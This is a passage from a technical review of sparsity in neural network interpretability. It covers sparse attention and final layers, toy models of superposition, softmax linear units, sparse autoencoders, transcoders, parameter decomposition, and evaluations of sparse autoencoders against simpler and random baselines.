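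Their stronger suggestion, that sparsity may make attention even less useful as an explanation, has weaker support. They report negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between the sparsity of attention and the spread of the words' influence on the final prediction. By their own definitions, this means that influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser, but they say it became more spread out. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins (2020) found that sparse attention did help with a different measure of explanation. The experiments give no good reason to treat sparse attention as a list of the important words, but they don't establish that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation. The experiments also used small classifiers, whereas *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies sparsity to the attention patterns of generative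 transformers.

### Making only the final layer sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, got a more encouraging result by leaving almost the whole network dense. The last layer of an image classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features below it. In ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of these features, and ordinarily every class uses all of them. Wong and colleagues kept the features and replaced only the final weights, using a descendant of the lasso called the elastic net. It adds this penalty to the prediction error:

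λ × [α Σ |w| + ½(1 − α) Σ w²]

The first term sets weights to zero, and the second encourages features that carry similar information to enter the model together, instead of one being picked arbitrarily.

About 20 to 30 features per class were enough for accuracy close to the original. On the ImageNet photographs, a standard ResNet-50 scored 74.0% with its dense final layer and 72.2% with a sparse one. The sparse layer's accuracy was 69.8% with only the ten strongest features for each class and 10.8% without them, so someone who reads those ten sees most of what the layer uses. The dense layer's accuracy was 58.5% with only its top ten and 55.2% without them, so looking at the largest weights of a dense layer is not a good substitute for making it sparse.

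Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. For each of 100 classes, they showed online workers pictures representing five of the features the model used for the class, with the weight of each. The workers weren't told the class, and had to choose which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability of belonging to it. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. With the sparse layer they did better than chance even when the correct photograph showed something from another class, so they were not just recognising the object.

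This is direct evidence that sparsity helped people understand a model, but the task was easier than predicting the model's decisions in general. The three photographs came from widely separated ranges of the model's scores. Five features also make up a larger share of the evidence in a sparse layer than in a dense one. This is an advantage of sparsity, but it leaves open how well people would cope with the complete list of features. Wong and colleagues used a network with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Such networks tend to have features that are easier to visualise. The researchers note that the pictures for standard networks are often hard to make sense of.

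The sparse layer also helped to find a flaw in a language model. Other researchers had trained a classifier of toxic comments not to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues gave it a sparse final layer and looked at which words activated the remaining features. Identity words made up 43% of the words shown for features that count against toxicity, which suggested that the bias had been reversed instead of removed. To check, they added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. This changed the verdict to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. It did the same in 62.2% of cases for the original model with its dense final layer, so that model had the flaw too.

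### Why the results differ

Pruning keeps weights based on their size or their effect on the loss, and neither criterion favours neurons that respond to a single concept. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.9 from a wheel detector, 0.8 from a dog-ear detector and fifty other weights below 0.05. Pruning removes the fifty small weights and leaves only two connections to examine, but the neuron still responds to both wheels and dog ears.

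Zhang suggests that the timing of sparsity matters too. Pruning removes weights after dense training has already organised the network's computation, whereas a network trained with sparse weights might organise its computation differently. Frankle and Bau's results complicate this explanation, because they retrained their pruned networks from almost the beginning and still found no more interpretable units. However, they took the pattern of connections from a trained dense network, and their measure could have missed an improvement.

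Sparse attention reduces the number of positions a model uses but does not separate the information mixed together at each one. The sparse final layer similarly reduces the number of features used for each class, but people in the human study could often recognise those features from a picture. A class score that depends on 20 features is easy to follow if they look like feathers or glass bottles, but remains unclear if each feature responds to several unrelated things. The lasso avoids this problem because its inputs are already named.

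None of these experiments aimed to make hidden neurons fire less often, so they do not test the hypothesis Khan and Stavness mentioned, that rarely active neurons are easier to interpret.

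## Superposition and the first language models trained to have readable neurons

Whether rarely active neurons are easier to interpret depends on why neurons respond to unrelated things. A widely accepted explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap. A feature's direction is the pattern of activity across the layer that represents it. In a layer of three neurons, a feature with its own neuron has a direction such as (1, 0, 0), while a feature spread over two neurons might have (0.7, 0.7, 0).

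This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the features it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

The network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to restore the original:

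h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and it reads a feature back by measuring how far h points in that feature's direction. Two settings describe the data. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero on a given input; otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Its importance, Iᵢ, is the weight of its error in the loss:

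loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with five features of differing importance and only two dimensions in h. When every feature was present on every input, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the other three, though it could still use the bias to output their average values. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

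Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. The cosine is how strongly one feature shows up when the network reads another. The table shows the outputs for directions of length 1 and a bias of zero, with each feature either absent or at its full strength of 1.

| Features present | Outputs for features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
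|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |

When only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours wrongly appear at 0.31. The two distant features would come out at −0.81, but ReLU sets them to the correct value, zero. Without ReLU, the squared error would be 1.5 instead of 0.19. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

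Storing two features perfectly and dropping three would be worse here. If one of the five features, chosen at random, appears at full strength, the network would miss it three times out of five, giving an average squared error of 0.6.

The pentagon fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, both nearly vanish, and feature 2, which is absent, looks the strongest. This does little harm if it seldom happens. When each feature is absent 95% of the time, exactly one of the five is present on about 20% of inputs, and two or more are present on about 2%. When each is absent half the time, two or more are present on 81% of inputs.

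The trained networks reduced the interference further with a slight negative bias and longer directions. For example, with a bias of −0.15 and a squared length of 1.15, feature 1 still comes out at 1, but each neighbour falls from 0.31 to 0.21 and the squared error falls from 0.19 to 0.08. But this also causes the same shrinkage as the L1 penalty in sparse coding, so a feature at half strength comes out at 0.425 instead of 0.5.

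As Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety group Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, though the Redwood group found that the switching points depend heavily on the activation function. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. Real layers also have far more dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02 or less, so many more features can fit with less interference between any two.

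Whether a network has preserved the features depends on how they are decoded. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the case of two features stored in one dimension. If h is the first feature minus the second, a positive h usually means the first is present, and a negative h usually means the second is. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly when they are rare enough. A purely linear decoder misses at least half the variation in each because it can't treat positive and negative values differently.

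### Rare features and polysemantic neurons

The network that produces the pentagon has no neurons in the usual sense, because h can be freely rotated, like the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on each number in h. In a network with ten features and five such neurons, each neuron tended to represent one feature when the features were common. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several.

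Here, sparsity in the data made neurons polysemantic, whereas people hope that making the neurons themselves sparse will make them monosemantic. If two features almost never occur together, the network loses little by assigning both to one neuron, and it can use the other neuron for something else.

A low firing rate is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron shared by several rare features can also fire rarely. If ten unrelated features each occur on 1% of tokens, a neuron that responds to all ten fires on about 10% of tokens, compared with 1% for a neuron dedicated to one of them. The neurons of T5-Base fire on 3% of tokens on average, and a neuron firing at that rate could in principle respond to 30 features that each occur once in every thousand tokens. Many features are rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about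 people whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from the toy networks but raised their loss. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. They also expected mixtures of experts to have less superposition than dense models, because a network that can skip unused neurons with little compute benefits less from having features share neurons.

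### An activation function that favours single neurons

A few months earlier, many of the same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had tried to make neurons more readable in full language models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that much of the earlier deep learning research on sparsity either did not aim for interpretability or treated it as "only a tertiary consideration", behind biological plausibility, efficiency and other modelling benefits. They note exceptions, such as work on word embeddings. Their own stated goal was to make models more interpretable without reducing performance.

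They changed the activation function in the MLP layers. The usual choice, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that sum. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

For four neurons with sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which total 114.6. The softmax weights are 0.476 for the large sums and 0.024 for the small ones, so the outputs are about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. If all four sums are 1, each weight is 0.25 and each output is also 0.25.

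SoLU leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged, turning (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the network spreads a feature of the same length over four neurons, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each output is only 0.5, and the length falls from 4 to 1. This favors aligning features with neurons during training. SoLU makes activations only approximately sparse, and it saves no computation, because the network still computes every neuron.

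On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap grew with model size. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU. With this change, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like standard models 0.95 to 1.05 times as large. They did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse on a test of factual knowledge.

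### How people rated the neurons

Three of the researchers rated the neurons by hand. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly and spent one or two minutes searching for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

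In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested per model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the effect shrank, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to identify in two minutes.

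Some of the improvement came from the extra layer normalisation added with SoLU. A 16-layer model with this normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models. The size of the improvement also depended on the rater. All three raters found about 60% of neurons interpretable in the SoLU models, but in the standard models one found about 20% and the other two about 40%.

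In a one-layer model, each neuron acts directly on the prediction of the next token, so the researchers could also check their interpretations against the neuron's outgoing weights. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its outgoing weights made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, as expected if the interpretation was right. In larger models, the researchers found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

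### Features that layer normalisation may hide

Layer normalisation restored performance, but possibly by allowing superposition again. It subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, apart from some learned adjustments, so the patterns (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). If SoLU has shrunk a feature that was spread over many neurons, normalisation can enlarge it again, unless a feature with its own neuron dominates the layer at the same time.

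The normalisation also cancels the sum in SoLU's formula, which is the same for every neuron, so the model's output is the same as if each neuron had computed x·eˣ on its own. Competition between neurons therefore changes only the activations before normalisation, which are the ones the raters saw.

To look for hidden features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. After normalisation, many more of the weaker activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and the researcher was not blinded, but this pattern would be expected if the neuron also represented other features at low strength.

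Elhage and colleagues caution that SoLU makes some features easier to see but may make others harder to find than in a standard model. Someone who looks only at the readable activations could wrongly believe they understood everything. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before, particularly in the first MLP layer.

They later became more pessimistic about their ratings as well. The ratings relied on each neuron's strongest activations, which show only whether it has a single meaning when it fires strongly. In their toy models, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic in this test, so SoLU could improve the score by shrinking the other features without removing them.

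The experiment also offers some evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged features from spreading over several neurons, and recovered when normalisation made spreading possible again. But the researchers originally added normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and these effects may account for part of the recovery.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

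SoLU alone reduced performance, which suggests that making neurons readable makes a network perform worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a case where it doesn't. They mixed 512 features at random into 64 numbers, with an average of eight features present at a time, and trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Unlike the earlier toy networks, this one had more neurons than features. They presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

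Jermyn and colleagues trained the network with different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each training step. The networks had the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers couldn't work out how those networks did the task.

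The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, as did the neurons that Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained with noise. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was no gradient to train on. They let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched off the drift for the second half of training.

This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. The best L1 penalty on activations gave a similar number of monosemantic neurons. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of compressed inputs, and they mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

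Common features made neurons more polysemantic in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, whereas rare features did so in those of Elhage and colleagues. When the average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of compressed inputs, Jermyn and colleagues' networks had almost no monosemantic neurons left. The results differ because Elhage and colleagues' networks had too few neurons, so rare features could usefully share them. Jermyn and colleagues' networks had more than enough neurons, but the 64 compressed inputs could not keep so many simultaneous features apart.

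Jermyn and colleagues' result depends on having enough neurons. The more monosemantic networks had slightly lower losses above 512 neurons, but slightly higher losses with 256 to 512. Wider layers also need more computation. They tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same computation. They also tried SoLU, which behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

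Nobody knows how many neurons a language model would need to represent every feature with a separate neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that building monosemantic models may be impractical until researchers have orders of magnitude more computing power.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

The toy models show that superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a stated method must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.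 ReLU favors features that align with neurons but does not guarantee alignment.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can lead features to share a neuron even when there are more neurons than features. Suppose 100 features each start by favouring one of 1,000 neurons at random. On average, about five pairs of features will favour the same neuron, although at least 900 neurons are free. If training then strengthens whichever connection was already strongest, these pairs will continue to share a neuron.

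*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same work as showing that sparse regularisation or noise can cause this kind of polysemanticity. This complicates the case for using either as a remedy, since Jermyn and colleagues obtained more monosemantic neurons with an L1 penalty, and Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues hoped noise would have the same effect. A penalty can encourage the network to represent each feature with a single neuron without preventing several features from sharing that neuron.

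Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition confuse words with concepts. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks might respond to the word "bank". A neuron might also respond to one concept that people don't recognise. Elhage and colleagues could not rule this out for a neuron that fired on cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars, though they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated features. Other neurons may respond to combinations of features because the network needs those combinations, as with mixed selectivity in the cortex. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientists' term for polysemanticity.

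In trained language models, the mix of superposition and dedicated neurons seems to vary with depth. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to high-level features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers need to look beyond neurons.

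The remedy depends on the cause. If the only problem is that features don't line up with individual neurons, a different set of axes would separate them. If features share neurons by accident, different starting weights or a different training procedure might give them separate neurons. But if the network represents more features than it has neurons, no set of axes can give each feature its own, and researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) looked for these directions with dictionary learning, which applies the idea of sparse coding to a trained network.

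## Sparse autoencoders: adding sparsity after training

From 2023, many researchers left the language model dense and put the sparsity in a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes the activations at one place in a trained model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The language model doesn't change, so its predictions cannot get worse, and the method works on models that are too expensive to retrain. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the model has neurons.

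Sparsity might also fail to make neurons monosemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried making a model's own activations sparse before they turned to dictionary learning, and they found that neurons could stay polysemantic because sharing a neuron can improve predictions. For example, suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The two choices would tie under the squared error that an SAE minimises, if the neuron had to reproduce four on/off signals, one per context.

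### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's activations x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

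Researchers call the entries of z "latents", a term that leaves open whether they match any feature the model uses. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and these directions make up the dictionary.

This is the sparse coding objective of 1996 with activations in place of image patches. The new part is the encoder, which computes the coefficients in one pass. Olshausen and Field searched for the best coefficients separately for every image, a method that Barez and colleagues say does not scale to modern language models. Training usually keeps every direction at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field kept rescaling their patterns.

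The pentagon from the toy models, in which five features share two numbers, shows how an encoder can separate overlapping features. If only feature 1 is present, measuring the activations along each feature's direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and a negative number for the other two. If the encoder multiplies each measurement by 1.45 and adds a bias of −0.45, feature 1 stays at 1 and ReLU sets the other four to 0. The decoder then multiplies feature 1's direction by 1, which restores the original two numbers.

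### Sparsity against accuracy

The L1 penalty shrinks strong activations, as it did in the original sparse coding model. Gao and colleagues avoided this with k-sparse autoencoders, which Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. These drop the penalty and use TopK in the encoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

In the pentagon, TopK with K = 1 keeps feature 1 at its true strength, even if that is only 0.5, which the encoder with the bias would reduce to about 0.28. But when two features occur together, an SAE with K = 1 loses one of them. BatchTopK therefore fixes only the average number of active latents across many tokens. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves activations above it unchanged.

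Allowing more active latents or using a larger dictionary reduces the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error to SAEs trained on GPT-4. The table gives its results for a few cases, as percentages of the error from always predicting the average activations.

| Latents in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
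| no limit | 20% | 18% |

Under the formula, some error remains even with a dictionary of unlimited size. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, which a dictionary cannot compress.

A small error in the activations can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Yet the same SAE preserves 98.2% of the model's performance by an older measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting all the activations to zero.

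More active latents don't always make an SAE easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that with more active latents, simple text patterns described the latents less well, although individual latents were better at detecting known properties such as sentiment. They also point out that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction becomes meaningless in the extreme, because an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every activation and reproduce each one perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining anything.

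Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which never fire. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents before they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. With these changes, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

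### From the first dictionaries to current ones

The first SAEs for language models, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in 2023, were trained on the activations of small transformers. Their latents were more monosemantic than neurons, and some fired on DNA sequences or legal language. In a small dictionary, one latent fired on base64 text. A larger dictionary had three such latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

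Researchers now publish collections of dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs at three places in every layer of the language models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents. The SAEs preserved the model's performance best in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and gradually better in deeper layers. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The larger dictionary was less reliable than the smaller one on the outputs of attention layers.

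In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. With 160 latents active, it explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The latents' written descriptions scored 0.90 on AutoInterp.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not how a layer computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduces transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, which is difficult with SAEs because each latent combines very many neurons. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output, which makes it a wider, sparser approximation of the layer.

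Suppose a latent in one transcoder has an activation of 3. Its direct effect on a latent in a later layer depends on the dot product of the direction the first writes to the residual stream and the direction the second responds to. If the dot product is 0.5, the first latent adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum that determines the second's activation. The 0.5 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, while the 3 depends on the input. This calculation leaves out effects that pass through attention or other layers.

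Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, accuracy and interpretability. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a further improvement from skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents, labels each latent by the passages that activate it most, and checks the labels by changing the latents' activations.

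In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones, so later layers don't have to represent the same feature again. Barez and colleagues report that when such a transcoder replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the replacement match the original model exactly on a single prompt, but only by freezing the attention patterns and adding back whatever the transcoder missed.

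### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for sparsity in the weights a model uses on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025. The idea is to write all the weights of a trained network as a sum of components:

weights = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires these components to add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

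A matrix that turns the inputs (a, b) into (2a, 3b) is the sum of one matrix that gives (2a, 0) and another that gives (0, 3b). When b is zero, removing the second matrix changes nothing. The same is true if the inputs and outputs are rotated so that neither matrix has any zero entries. The components can therefore be used sparsely even when the model has no weight sparsity.

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then runs the network again with only the top K components and trains them to give the original output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* counts the remaining components as inactive only if any combination of them can be removed, partly or wholly, without changing the output. Without this condition, two important components that cancel each other could both count as inactive.

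The stochastic version replaces the fixed K with a learned estimate of each component's importance. It uses the simplest kind of component, which responds to one direction and writes another, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. Both methods worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a whole language model and searches for the combinations of supposedly inactive components whose removal does the most harm. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that this model had only four layers and proposes learning a dictionary of activations and a set of weight components together to make the method easier to scale.

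### Different dictionaries, different features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on one complete list of indivisible units. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

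In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on "make sure". Adding such a latent to the smallest dictionary tended to reduce its error, so that dictionary had been missing information. Adding a latent that had a close match tended to increase the error, because it duplicated what was already there.

The larger dictionaries were more complete, but their latents could often be divided into parts. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, with only 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts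 explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for many of the latents.

Training for sparsity favours these combined latents. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" in separate directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two latents can describe a blue square with an L1 of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can describe it with an L1 of 1.41, and only one latent is active instead of two. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of nine combinations therefore gives sparser activations than one of six basic properties. If the model handles colour and shape separately, the dictionary of combinations does not show this.

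The pressure for sparsity can also keep a latent from activating on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning. In feature absorption, a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word already covers it. A detector based on the first latent would then miss the word. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which the features an SAE recovered also depended on how many latents could be active at once.

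Barez and colleagues report that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starts, often share fewer than half of their features, although common and clear ones tend to recur. This variation makes it hard to treat a single latent as a part of the model. In reply to their own objection, Leask and colleagues say that dictionaries may still be useful, and suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This defence is reasonable, but it means that SAEs have to be judged by what people can do with them.

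### Comparisons with simpler methods

One such task is steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to make it write about a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. A simple alternative, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

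For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts. However, simple methods such as difference-in-means learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while SAEs learn their dictionaries without labels.

Two replies attribute the poor results to the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that some latents respond to a concept in the input while others affect the output, and that few do both. When latents were chosen for their effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among the methods that change activations at layer 31 of the larger model, and they reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the latents, which brought SAEs close to the score of LoRA,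 a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

These results show that the dictionaries already contained useful directions, but not that people can easily find them. Using supervision also loses part of the advantage of learning without labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that swapping some top-ranked latents for random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that high sparsity may not be crucial for success, so it is unclear how much an SAE's sparsity contributes.

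Probing is a second task. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to decide, for example, whether a headline appeared on a front page. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 such classification tasks, either on the raw activations or on the SAE latents that differed most between the two answers. They tested whether a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get a better final result by including SAEs among those methods.

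With plenty of data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test accuracy would fall slightly. SAEs did not help on average when examples were few, unevenly split or mislabelled. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

The latents' labels sometimes helped explain why. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant latent made the probe work better in other languages. But Kantamneni and colleagues got many of the same insights from simpler methods. Their strongest claim is about probing, where a researcher already knows what to look for, and they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. A dictionary might be more useful for finding properties nobody has thought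 to test.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Scores such as explained variance and AutoInterp would mean little if a random dictionary did equally well. Korznikov and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the TopK version recovered 43%.

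When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. TopK's success shows that the features could be found and that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee finding them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit allows fewer other solutions.

They then tested real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where nobody knows the true features. In one SAE, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 on AutoInterp, compared with 85% and 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It was also about as good as an ordinary SAE for probing and for changing a single fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

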